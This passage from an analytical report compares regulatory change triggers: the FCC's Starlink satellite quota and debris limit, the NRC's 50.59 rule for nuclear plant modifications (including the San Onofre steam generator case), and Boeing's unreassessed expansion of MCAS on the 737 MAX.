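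The changes tightened the limit relative to the size of the fleet, because SpaceX may now launch twice as many satellites under the same 100 object-years. They also loosened it, because each failure at a lower altitude uses up fewer object-years. The count does not account for size, although larger dead satellites are easier to hit. TechFreedom (2024), an American think tank, called the measure "rough but useful" and proposed adding mass, cross-section and orbit to it.

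By 2026 the companies had reversed their positions on the stop condition. Kuiper and Telesat, a Canadian satellite operator, asked the FCC to remove it from SpaceX's licence. SpaceX did not ask for this, and in 2023 had supported imposing the same condition on other constellations. One likely explanation is that SpaceX could meet the limit easily, while its competitors feared that the FCC would apply it to them. The FCC kept the condition because it was not restricting SpaceX, and because the full Commission had not yet decided petitions from LeoLabs and Viasat about its terms.

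The other half of the original plan, including the satellites above 600 km, remains deferred, along with some of the radio frequencies SpaceX requested. The Bureau said it would use the failure reports when it considers any further satellites.

### Astronomy and re-entry

The licence sets no comparable numerical limit to protect astronomy. Satellites reflect sunlight and leave streaks across telescope images. NASA estimated that the full constellation could put a Starlink satellite in every image from its asteroid surveys, and the astronomer Roberto Trotta told the FCC that it could corrupt up to half of all astronomical images. Another astronomer, Meredith Rawls, called SpaceX's countermeasures "voluntary, insufficient, and in the case of Starlink Gen2, untested". SpaceX replied that it would use mirror film and dark paint, and aimed to make the satellites invisible to the naked eye in their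 working orbits.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds many American observatories, encouraged operators to dim their satellites to 7th magnitude or fainter, slightly too dim for the naked eye. The FCC could have used this measurable threshold in the licence, but it instead required SpaceX to coordinate with the NSF towards an agreement and to report on its progress each year. The licence therefore sets no brightness level at which SpaceX must stop launching.

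The quota led the Bureau to reconsider the astronomers' 2022 letters when it was about to allow more satellites, even though none of the astronomers had written again. It found that SpaceX's commitments were still sufficient, and noted that the lower orbits would put the satellites below the Hubble Space Telescope. The International Dark-Sky Association (2023) had meanwhile challenged the first grant in court and lost.

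The second hearing produced less on re-entry. Critics wanted the FCC to review, under NEPA, how satellites burning up on re-entry affect the atmosphere. In 2022 the FCC found the evidence too uncertain to require a review, but it made SpaceX promise to work with scientists on measuring the particles that burning satellites release. In 2026 the FCC wrote that the objectors had still not presented any specific evidence of harm, and it again required no environmental review. Deferring part of a plan gives researchers time to study such a question, but this helps the next decision only if someone does the research first.

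### The quota and the measured limit

The quota made SpaceX return for permission even though its satellites were performing well. The FCC took 15 months to decide, but the delay need not have stopped launches, because the fleet of just over 9,000 was still below the 11,908 satellites that SpaceX could fly across both generations. A quota also lets the regulator examine any issue at each review, including harms that nobody was measuring. But it offers no protection between reviews, so if several hundred of the first 7,500 satellites had failed in orbit, the quota alone would have let SpaceX keep launching.

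The object-year limit is meant for that situation, and it is binding because only the FCC can lift the halt. But the limit depends on SpaceX's own figures, and a failure in early December need not appear in a report until July. Outsiders with radar can detect some dead satellites, but the estimates of how long those satellites will stay in orbit come from SpaceX. A halt also would not remove the satellites that triggered it.

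The total also never resets, so at two failures a year, each adding five object-years, SpaceX would pass 100 object-years in the eleventh year even if its satellites became no less reliable. The satellites are designed to last about five years and must be replaced constantly, so a long halt would shrink the network. This gives SpaceX a strong reason to avoid failures, but it could also make the FCC reluctant to enforce the condition against a service that many people depend on.

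The licence also sets deadlines that encourage faster expansion. SpaceX must be operating half of its authorised satellites by December 2028 and the rest by December 2031, or the FCC may reduce the licence to the number then in use. The FCC kept these dates when it doubled the constellation, so the 2028 target rose from 3,750 satellites to 7,500.

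## Nuclear power plants: the test that decides when a change needs approval

SpaceX must return to the FCC before it exceeds its quota of satellites, even if it thinks the next launch would be safe. The operator of an American nuclear power plant has more freedom, because it decides for itself whether each change to the plant needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The regulation that allows this, 10 CFR 50.59, dates from 1962, so there are decades of experience with a legal trigger that operators apply themselves.

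A nuclear plant moves beyond its assessed limits mainly because engineers change it. It may run for more than 40 years, during which they replace pumps, rewrite procedures and redo safety calculations. Most of these changes are harmless, but each takes the plant a little further from the one the NRC originally licensed.

### The baseline and the eight criteria

A plant's baseline assessment is its final safety analysis report. It describes the equipment and procedures, the accidents the plant must withstand, and the calculations showing that it can do so. The operator has to update the report as the plant changes.

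Under the current rule in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator may change what the report describes, or run a test that the report does not describe, without asking the NRC, with two main exceptions. If the change affects the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, or meets any of eight criteria, the NRC must approve a licence amendment before the operator makes the change.

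| | The operator needs approval if the change would | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent | An accident not expected in the plant's lifetime becomes one expected once |
| 2 | Make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to fail | The stress in a pipe exceeds the engineering code's limit |
| 3 | More than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident in the report | The calculated dose from a fuel-handling accident rises from 25 to 65 rem |
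| 4 | More than minimally increase the dose from an equipment failure in the report | A failed filter would release much more radioactive material |
| 5 | Make a different type of accident possible | Radioactive material could escape by a new route |
| 6 | Make possible an equipment failure with a result that the report does not cover | New control-room paint gives off toxic fumes in the heat of an accident |
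| 7 | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | The operator raises the design pressure of the containment building |
| 8 | Depart from a calculation method used in the report | The operator adopts a computer model that the NRC has not approved for that purpose |

The rem is a unit of radiation dose. The paint example comes from *NRC May I?* (Lochbaum, 2014), a guide for activists on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

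An operator can't use an improvement on one criterion to offset a worse result on another. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual chapter for the agency's inspectors, explains that if a change makes an accident rarer but a safety pump less reliable, the operator must judge the effect on the pump separately. Only the first four criteria allow a minimal increase.

A change can meet a criterion without being dangerous. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, calls the rule a "regulatory threshold" for prior approval "rather than a safety or acceptability test". An operator can therefore send a change for review without conceding that anything is wrong with it. It also follows that an operator's belief that a change is safe is not enough to justify making it without approval.

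### Screening, evaluation and reporting

Most operators follow NEI 96-07, guidance written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The NRC accepted it in 2000 as a way to comply with the rule. An operator first checks whether a more specific regulation covers the change, such as the one for security plans. It then screens the change by asking whether it could adversely affect any function, procedure or calculation that the safety report relies on. The size of the effect doesn't matter at this stage. Any change that could have an adverse effect, even if it also has benefits, needs a full evaluation, in which the operator compares it in writing with all eight criteria.

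Screening takes some judgement because the report doesn't list every part. A pump's bearings may not appear in it, but the pump's performance does, so an engineer who changes the bearings has to consider how the change affects that performance. The NRC warns inspectors in its manual that a word search of the report can miss such indirect effects.

Operators conduct about 475 screenings per reactor each year but only about five full evaluations, according to *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General. They must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, they send the NRC a brief description of the changes they made under the rule and a summary of each evaluation, so the NRC may learn of a change two years after the operator made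 it. The summaries don't cover changes that the operator screened out, because those had no full evaluation.

The main check on these decisions is an inspection every three years. At the average rates, a two-reactor plant would produce about 2,850 screenings and 30 full evaluations between inspections. Inspectors who visited the two-reactor San Onofre plant in 2009 sampled 35 items. A sample of that size could cover nearly every full evaluation but only about 1% of the screenings.

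Lochbaum wrote that inspectors checked less than 1% of evaluations and had still found dozens of violations in recent years. The 1% figure fits screenings better than full evaluations. He added that each violation might represent 99 others among the unchecked decisions. That estimate is fair only if inspectors chose their samples at random. If they concentrate on the changes that look most doubtful, the true number is lower. Even so, the NRC never sees most of the decisions that a change doesn't need its approval.

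### What counts as minimal

The rule sets no numerical threshold for the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment failure. Under the NRC's manual, the operator considers whether the change has a discernible effect on them, and may use engineering judgement to decide. The change must also leave an accident in its existing frequency class, such as events not expected during the plant's life. NRC staff met NEI in March 1999 to discuss a more precise definition, but NEI concluded that it could offer nothing more definite than its existing guidance (NRC, 1999).

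In a draft appendix to the guidance, NEI (2011) sets the allowed increase in radiation dose at 10% of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. The NRC's manual uses the same fraction but also caps the resulting dose at the guideline value that NRC reviewers apply to that type of accident.

In one of the manual's examples, the calculated thyroid dose from a fuel-handling accident is 50 rem, the limit is 300 and the guideline is 75. The remaining margin is 250 rem, and a single change may raise the dose by at most a tenth of that, or 25 rem. An increase to 70 rem is within this allowance and below the guideline, so the operator can proceed without approval. In another example, a change would raise the dose from 25 rem to 65. The new dose would still be below the guideline, but the increase of 40 rem exceeds the allowance of 27.5, so the operator must apply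 for an amendment.

### Ten small changes

Once the operator has made a change, the new dose becomes the starting point for the next one. If M₀ is the original margin and every change uses its full 10%, the margin left after n changes is:

Mₙ = M₀ × 0.9ⁿ

After ten changes, about 35% of the original margin (0.9¹⁰) remains, although the NRC has approved none of the changes. The remaining margin depends on what the operator compares each change with.

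| How the 10% allowance works | Margin left after ten changes |
|---|---|
| Each change may use 10% of the original margin | 0% |
| Each change may use 10% of the current margin | 35% |
| All changes together may use 10% of the original margin | 90% |

The middle row follows the NRC's rule, which counts the changes that the operator has made since the report was last updated. This is safer than judging each change against an old report as if the other nine had never happened. But none of the rule's eight criteria requires adding up the increases since the NRC last reviewed the plant, as the bottom row would.

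In some cases, the guideline values limit how far repeated small changes can raise the dose. In the fuel-handling example, a first change that used the whole allowance would raise the dose from 50 to 75 rem, which is the ceiling, and the next increase would normally need approval. The ceiling helps less when it is close to the legal limit. In the manual's control room example, operators would receive a calculated 4 rem after an accident, and the limit is 5 rem. A single change that raised the dose to 4.5 rem would need approval because it would use half of the remaining margin. But seven separate changes, each using 10% of the margin left at the time, would raise the dose to about 4.52 rem without any approval.

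This is a worst case. Many changes have no effect on doses, and the NRC chose its limits cautiously. Operators must also keep to engineering codes and other fixed requirements however many changes they make. A gradual rise in accident frequencies would be harder to notice, though, because there is no calculation to check. Suppose the estimate of an accident's frequency is so rough that nobody could detect a 5% increase. Ten such increases, each of which might pass the test, would raise the frequency by 63%.

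Under the manual, inspectors should also expect a separate evaluation of each change unless the changes depend on one another to work. This stops an operator from using an improvement in one place to hide a deterioration in another. It also allows the kind of splitting that critics of the Boca Chica reviews complained about, because nobody has to assess the combined effect of technically independent changes.

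### Millstone Unit 1

The test works only if the operator compares how it runs the plant with what the safety report describes. In 1995, the operator of Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, was found to have been refuelling it in a way that fell outside the analysis and assumptions in its report. The discovery led the NRC's chairman to question the whole system of letting operators make changes without approval, and the staff began a review.

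Thompson's paper describes a gap the staff found between the rule and industry practice. The rule at that time required approval if a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", which included any case where the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". The staff took this literally, so any increase in the calculated dose required approval, as did uncertainty about whether an accident had become more likely. For years, however, many operators had used looser industry guidance from 1989, which sometimes allowed doses to rise above the values in the report without approval. The staff now warned that anyone who followed this part of the guidance could face enforcement action.

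The reports were also incomplete. The NRC had not enforced its requirement to update them thoroughly, so some reports left out modifications that operators had made in response to new safety requirements. If a report left out a piece of equipment, the operator could later change that equipment without applying the test. Some operators also wanted to delete material they considered unnecessary, and no rule or guidance covered this. The NRC staff held that an operator could remove a description only if the plant or procedure had itself changed.

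Despite these problems, the staff did not think the system had failed. They had concerns about only a small share of the situations operators evaluate, and they believed operators who followed the industry guidance were highly likely to identify significant changes. Inspections had found that evaluations improved after the guidance came out. These conclusions rested partly on inspection samples, which can reveal poor evaluations more easily than changes that an operator never recognised as changes.

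### Defects that become changes

When a plant departs from its report because something is broken, NRC rules require the operator to correct the defect promptly, and an operator who does so needs no evaluation under 50.59. If the repair requires a shutdown, the operator may wait for the next suitable one, provided the plant can operate safely in the meantime.

If the plant then shuts down for long enough to fix the defect, but the operator restarts it without doing so, the staff would treat this as a "de facto change". The operator has effectively chosen to run a different plant from the one described in the report, and must promptly apply the test to that choice. The same applies if it decides to accept the defect permanently or introduces a workaround. The staff did accept some reasons for not making the repair during the shutdown, such as a lack of specialised equipment or too little time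 to design it.

The rules for a defect were more lenient than those for a planned change. If the defect turned out to need NRC approval, a plant that was already running could normally continue, as long as the necessary equipment still worked and the operator applied for an amendment within days. Once shut down, the plant could not restart until the operator had fixed the defect or obtained approval.

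During the later consultation on the rule, one commenter asked the NRC to limit it to proposed changes and leave out de facto ones. The 2021 manual still requires operators to apply the test to any unintended departure from the report that they do not reverse, even if it has existed since the plant was first licensed. A system can leave its assessed limits through neglect, and a trigger that applies only when an operator decides to do something new would miss this.

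### The rule of 1999

In March 1998 the commissioners told the staff to clarify the rule and to let operators make changes that involved only minimal increases in probability or consequences, according to the NRC guide that later endorsed NEI 96-07. The NRC published the new version in October 1999 and dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because, as its *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) explains, people confused whether a change was safe with whether the NRC should review it. The agency split the old wording into eight criteria. It also defined a "change" to include additions to the plant and alterations to the calculations behind it.

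Millstone had drawn attention to an operator working outside its baseline, but the reform required approval less often than the staff's literal reading of the old rule had. There was a reasonable case for this, because trivial changes could require a full licence amendment under the old wording, and a strict trigger is of limited use if many operators interpret it differently from the regulator. The drawback was that the new term, "minimal", left much of the judgement to the operator.

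The NRC also decided how much of a change an operator can make before approval. Several operators wanted to install and test large modifications while they waited for permission to use them. The agency agreed, provided that the installation and testing did not themselves need approval. If the NRC later refuses permission, the operator bears the loss. It may already have spent much of the money by then, as with SpaceX's launch tower at Boca Chica.

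### San Onofre

In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison installed new steam generators in Units 2 and 3 of its San Onofre nuclear plant. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the separate water around them. The tubes also keep radioactive water inside the reactor's circuit, so they are part of the barrier against a release.

Edison evaluated the new equipment under 50.59 and did not obtain a licence amendment for the replacement. This was the usual practice. The Inspector General, the NRC's internal watchdog, found that 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under the rule since 1989, and that only six replacements came after an amendment.

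In January 2012, about a year after the replacement in Unit 3, control-room staff detected a small leak and shut the reactor down. The leak came from a single tube, but inspectors then found that tubes in both of the unit's steam generators had been rubbing against each other and against the bars meant to restrain them. Unit 2, already closed for refuelling, also had unexpected wear.

A special NRC inspection found a likely common cause in the computer modelling of how water and steam flow through the generators. The agency later blamed vibration caused by changes to the generators' design, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. In October 2012 Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days and then inspect the tubes again, according to the NRC. Edison applied for a licence amendment for that unit the following April.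 On 7 June 2013, before the NRC had finished its review, Edison announced it would close both units permanently. Its letter to the NRC gave no reason.

### What the Inspector General found

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued in a June 2012 petition to the NRC that Edison had broken the rule by replacing the generators without an amendment. Members of Congress also questioned whether Edison had broken the rule. The Inspector General's staff interviewed 30 NRC employees and four current or former Edison employees, and published their findings in October 2014.

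They concluded that the NRC had missed an opportunity in 2009. That year's inspection team had chosen the steam generator evaluation as one of its 35 items and accepted Edison's conclusion that no amendment was necessary. After the shutdown, NRC specialists read the same documents and found that some of Edison's conclusions were not well enough supported, and that Edison had not listed changes in calculation methods that it should have considered for screening. By then, nobody could answer some of the specialists' questions from the available information. The inspector who had reviewed the package said he might have probed further if he had had more experience.

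The 2012 special inspection team also reviewed the package and identified two changes of method that Edison had not adequately addressed. It later decided that neither had required an amendment. The Inspector General objected to the reasoning. Under the eighth criterion, an operator may switch to another method without seeking approval for the change if the NRC has already approved the new method for the "intended" application, but the team had relied on approvals for "similar" applications at other plants. The team also did not document a conclusion on whether the replacement as a whole had needed an amendment.

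NRC officials did not agree on that question either. Based on what the NRC had reviewed, the leader of the inspection team and a deputy regional administrator thought no amendment was needed, but both accepted that sampling could have missed something. The acting director of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell, because there might be gaps in what Edison had screened or evaluated. A former deputy regional administrator believed Edison should have applied for an amendment. He also thought the design was fundamentally flawed and that the NRC would not have approved it.

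His view is the strongest evidence that a review would have prevented the failure, but he gave it with hindsight. NRC reviewers might have questioned the flow model, or they might have accepted its results as Edison did. An amendment would at least have required the agency to write a safety evaluation of the design before installation. The 2009 inspection was narrower. One senior manager pointed out that inspectors were there to check whether operators had correctly decided if a change needed approval, not to find design flaws. If the operator misses a flaw and wrongly decides that the change needs no approval, an inspector who checks only the paperwork is unlikely to catch either mistake.

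The report also found that the baseline problem from the 1990s persisted. Regional staff had noticed many changes to San Onofre's steam generators over 25 years that did not appear in the updated safety report or did not match the original one. NRC project managers were supposed to review each update from an operator within 90 days. Of 21 recent updates the Inspector General examined, they had reviewed five on time, seven within a year and nine after more than a year. Only two of the reviews referred to the operator's list of changes under 50.59. San Onofre had submitted six updates in ten years, and the NRC had documented two reviews. Two project managers called the reviews a low priority, while a more senior official considered them critical.

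Several NRC managers acknowledged shortcomings in Edison's package but defended the overall approach of inspecting samples and relying on the judgement of inspectors with different backgrounds. The managers, specialists and inspectors generally agreed that training and guidance needed to improve. In a separate memo on the lessons of San Onofre, NRC staff noted the Inspector General's three issues and examined the agency's response to the event under eight topics. The 2021 manual chapter gives inspectors detailed instructions on each criterion, including the requirement that a new method be approved for the intended application. These instructions should help inspectors assess the evaluations they select, but they don't change who does the screening.

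### The proposals of 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades. The proposal responds to Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed the agency in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency estimated that the package could save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Two of the changes would amend 50.59.

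One proposal would let operators use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are to lead to serious accidents. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that an operator could use the estimated frequency of reactor core damage, or of a large early release of radioactive material, to argue that a change causes no more than a minimal increase. The operator would also have to consider safety margins and whether the plant still had several independent layers of protection. The method would be optional and would supplement the existing analysis.

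This would reverse a position that the NRC has held since 1999. Under its current manual, inspectors must make sure that operators do not base their decisions on these overall risk figures, because a fall in one risk can hide a rise in another. For example, a change could make an accident less likely to start but a safety system more likely to fail, leaving the estimated frequency of core damage the same. One advantage of the proposal is that core damage is closer to what the public cares about than a small change in one component. An estimate for the whole plant could also show the combined effect of many small changes, if the NRC required operators to track it. However, the result would depend on a risk model that the operator maintains.

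Under the other proposal, which concerns the eighth criterion, an operator could change some of the calculation methods in its safety report without approval if it used an NRC-approved programme for checking models and estimating their uncertainty. The NRC would review the programme instead of each new model. The agency argues that the current rule discourages improvement, since an operator may need an amendment just because a better tool differs from the one in its report. But at San Onofre the NRC traced the trouble partly to modelling, and its specialists found that Edison had not listed some method changes for screening. An approved programme might have made that work more disciplined, but it would also give the NRC fewer chances to review a particular model before an operator relied on it.

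The same package would amend the rules on design changes in Parts 52 and 53 of the NRC's regulations, which cover newer ways of licensing reactors. Under Part 52, an operator generally needs an exemption to depart from Tier 1, the most tightly controlled information about a certified design. The proposal would allow certain departures without one. The NRC cites the construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4, in Georgia, where it says some of the Tier 1 changes that needed approval may not have been important to safety. The proposal would also stop the NRC from ordering changes to a certified design on the grounds that they would increase standardisation.

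The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend parts 2, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 71 and 100 of the regulations, but not part 72, which contains 72.48, a nearly identical rule for spent-fuel storage. A separate proposal from June 2026 covers the nuclear fuel cycle, and the NRC planned to ask for comments on how it controls changes there too, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026).

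The changes to 50.59 were still a proposal in November 2026, so the eight criteria continued to apply. The NRC published the proposed text in the Federal Register on 16 July and accepted comments until 31 August. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told POWER that he expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The NRC has already finished other parts of its reform, including new hearing rules, published on 3 November, that generally place disputes over licence amendments on a 12-month schedule, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports. A more predictable process may make operators less reluctant to apply for approval. The agency is also losing staff. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell describes those who have left as the most senior and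 experienced, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. If operators gain more freedom to decide which changes need approval, the NRC will depend more on inspectors who can tell when an operator has decided wrongly.

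## The Boeing 737 MAX: a flight control function changed after its safety assessment

While the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing could largely decide for itself whether a change needed further review, as the operators of American nuclear plants can. The company assessed the hazards of one version of a flight control function, then made the function stronger and extended it to lower speeds without updating the system safety assessment. The MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

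### What MCAS did

The MAX is a derivative of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. It has larger engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG. Early tests showed that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS activated without a command from the pilots, but only when they were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

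Investigators emphasize different purposes for MCAS. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concludes that Boeing wanted mainly to meet the handling rules at high speed. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the first crash, adds a commercial aim, which was to make the MAX handle so much like the NG that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. Avoiding that training mattered to airlines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

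The function's first version was for tight turns at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In late 2012, Boeing's pilots tested in a simulator what would happen if it moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. Boeing rated this failure "major" in normal flight, the second least severe of four classes (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic). The class determines how unlikely a failure must be and how thoroughly the manufacturer has to analyse it.

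### The change in 2016

In March 2016, Boeing decided that MCAS should also improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. It raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser to 2.5 degrees at low speed, but left the high-speed limit almost unchanged at 0.65 degrees. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the first version also needed a sensor to detect high g-forces before it could activate, and that Boeing dropped this condition because a slow aircraft may approach a stall without high g-forces. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from either could now activate MCAS. If the reading stayed high after the pilots corrected the stabiliser, MCAS moved it again five seconds later.

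The higher limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so under the original limit of 0.6 degrees it would stop after 2.2 seconds, however slowly the pilots reacted. Under the new limit, a single activation could last more than nine seconds. The aircraft was certified on the assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only 1.1 degrees.

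The documents did not keep pace with the design. The table follows JATR's findings, except for the hazard rating, which comes from KNKT.

| Document | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Software requirements | Boeing added the low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E |
| Hazard rating | Boeing reconsidered it and kept it at "major" |
| System safety assessment | Boeing did not update it beyond Revision C, which covered only high speeds |
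| Certification plans | Boeing did not add the low-speed function |
| Draft operating manual for pilots | It lost its description of MCAS during certification |

### Why Boeing kept the old rating

Boeing said the change had not affected the worst case. Its pilots had rated a failure at high speed as more serious than one at low speed, where they considered even the full movement "minor". Since the high-speed limit had barely changed, Boeing concluded that the overall rating still held and the safety assessment needed no revision. It also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the stabiliser after each.

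This argument would have been sound if the pilots' response had been certain. But in the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly rather than simulating a faulty sensor. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, points out that a false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. Boeing tested whether pilots could counter the stabiliser's movement, but not whether they would recognise it among these other warnings.

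Boeing also had evidence that pilots could take longer to recognise a false activation. In 2012 one of its test pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Under the 2016 limit, ten seconds was long enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees.

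Accounts of the 2016 tests conflict. According to KNKT's description of Boeing's assessment, pilots tried the full low-speed movement in a simulator. AirlineRatings, a trade website reporting on the same investigation, wrote that Boeing had not tested 2.5 degrees in a simulator or examined repeated activations. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The accounts may conflict partly because of confusion with a second hazard, a three-second runaway of the stabiliser, for which Boeing decided no low-speed simulator test was necessary. Even in the account most favourable to Boeing, the company kept the rating after the test and did not begin a new safety assessment.

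Boeing used a similar worst-case argument and missed that MCAS had made a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor dangerous. It relied on its earlier analysis of a double failure, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave a false reading. It had already classed this combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it introduced MCAS. But a single failure is far more common than a double one. If each failure had a probability of 1 in 100,000 and they were independent, the combination would have a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

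JATR also objected to one of the probability calculations. Boeing rated an MCAS failure during unusual manoeuvres as "hazardous", so its probability had to be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying such a manoeuvre. MCAS could then fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and still meet the requirement. JATR thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculations like this.

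### What the FAA knew

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in its delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. JATR found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work, and believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

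The FAA received Boeing's hazard information only shortly before it authorised its own certification flights in August 2016. JATR considered this much too late to influence the design. The FAA also received only a summary, and important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal documents.

Boeing's in-person disclosures to the FAA are harder to establish. JATR found that the agency was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that separate groups had received the information in fragments. The panel could not tell what Boeing had said in its briefings. In a January 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about the low-speed expansion. According to the settlement, other Boeing employees had disclosed the expansion to the FAA staff who assessed airworthiness. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots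 of fraud in 2022.

If the settlement is right, some people at the FAA knew about the change to MCAS, but those deciding on training did not. They approved the MAX without requiring simulator training. No rule required another safety assessment when Boeing expanded MCAS, so nobody had to bring the two groups together.

The House committee's Democratic majority accused Boeing of withholding crucial information and the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. JATR directed its criticism more at the rules. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, the existing procedure for deciding whether the MAX needed a new certificate. The rule lets a manufacturer reassess only the changed parts of an aircraft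 and whatever they affect. JATR concluded that the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects or with how pilots would cope.

### The crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Bali to Jakarta with a newly installed sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. Under Indonesian rules this was a serious incident that required an investigation, but the captain did not report the stall warning, the difficulty of controlling the aircraft or that he had switched off the motor. The airline's safety department did not process his report until office hours the next day.

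Another crew took off in the same aircraft that morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In November the FAA told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser if a sensor gave false readings. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis that December, which the House committee later made public, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

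On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The left sensor had suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew apparently used the switches the FAA had recommended, but the nose was already too far down and they struggled to hold it up. Flight recorder data suggest that they later turned the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

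In their final report on this accident, published in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed repeated MCAS activations and attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical fault that had existed since production. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor and that the report included too little about the crew's performance. On either account, one bad sensor reading was enough to activate MCAS.

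The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The new software compares readings from both sensors and normally acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had hoped to avoid.

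### The 2020 Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires a manufacturer of large airliners to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that operates important flight controls without a command from the crew. The manufacturer must also submit a safety assessment of each such system, even if the FAA has delegated other parts of the certification. The manufacturer must tell the FAA if a later discovery, or a change in the design or analysis, would materially alter this information.

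These duties would probably have covered the 2016 change even if Boeing had kept MCAS in the "major" class, because they apply to what a system does and not to how its manufacturer rates the hazard. But the manufacturer still first decides whether a change is material, and disclosure does not automatically reopen the whole assessment. The FAA has to recognise the significance of what it receives, although it can withhold certification until it is satisfied.

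The Act therefore requires the FAA to set several milestones during certification at which it considers whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. Before delegating the review of certain critical design features, the FAA must also examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The operating manual must describe automatic systems like MCAS and explain what to do if they fail. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with what Boeing promised Southwest, which was at least $1 million per aircraft.

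The FAA has done much of this, though some of it slowly. In January 2023 it issued a policy explaining what safety-critical information manufacturers must disclose. In 2024 it updated its rules on system safety assessments, a change that an advisory group had recommended as early as 2001 and that JATR had urged the FAA to speed up. That year it also required large aircraft manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, formal company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards, but gave them until 2027 to comply.

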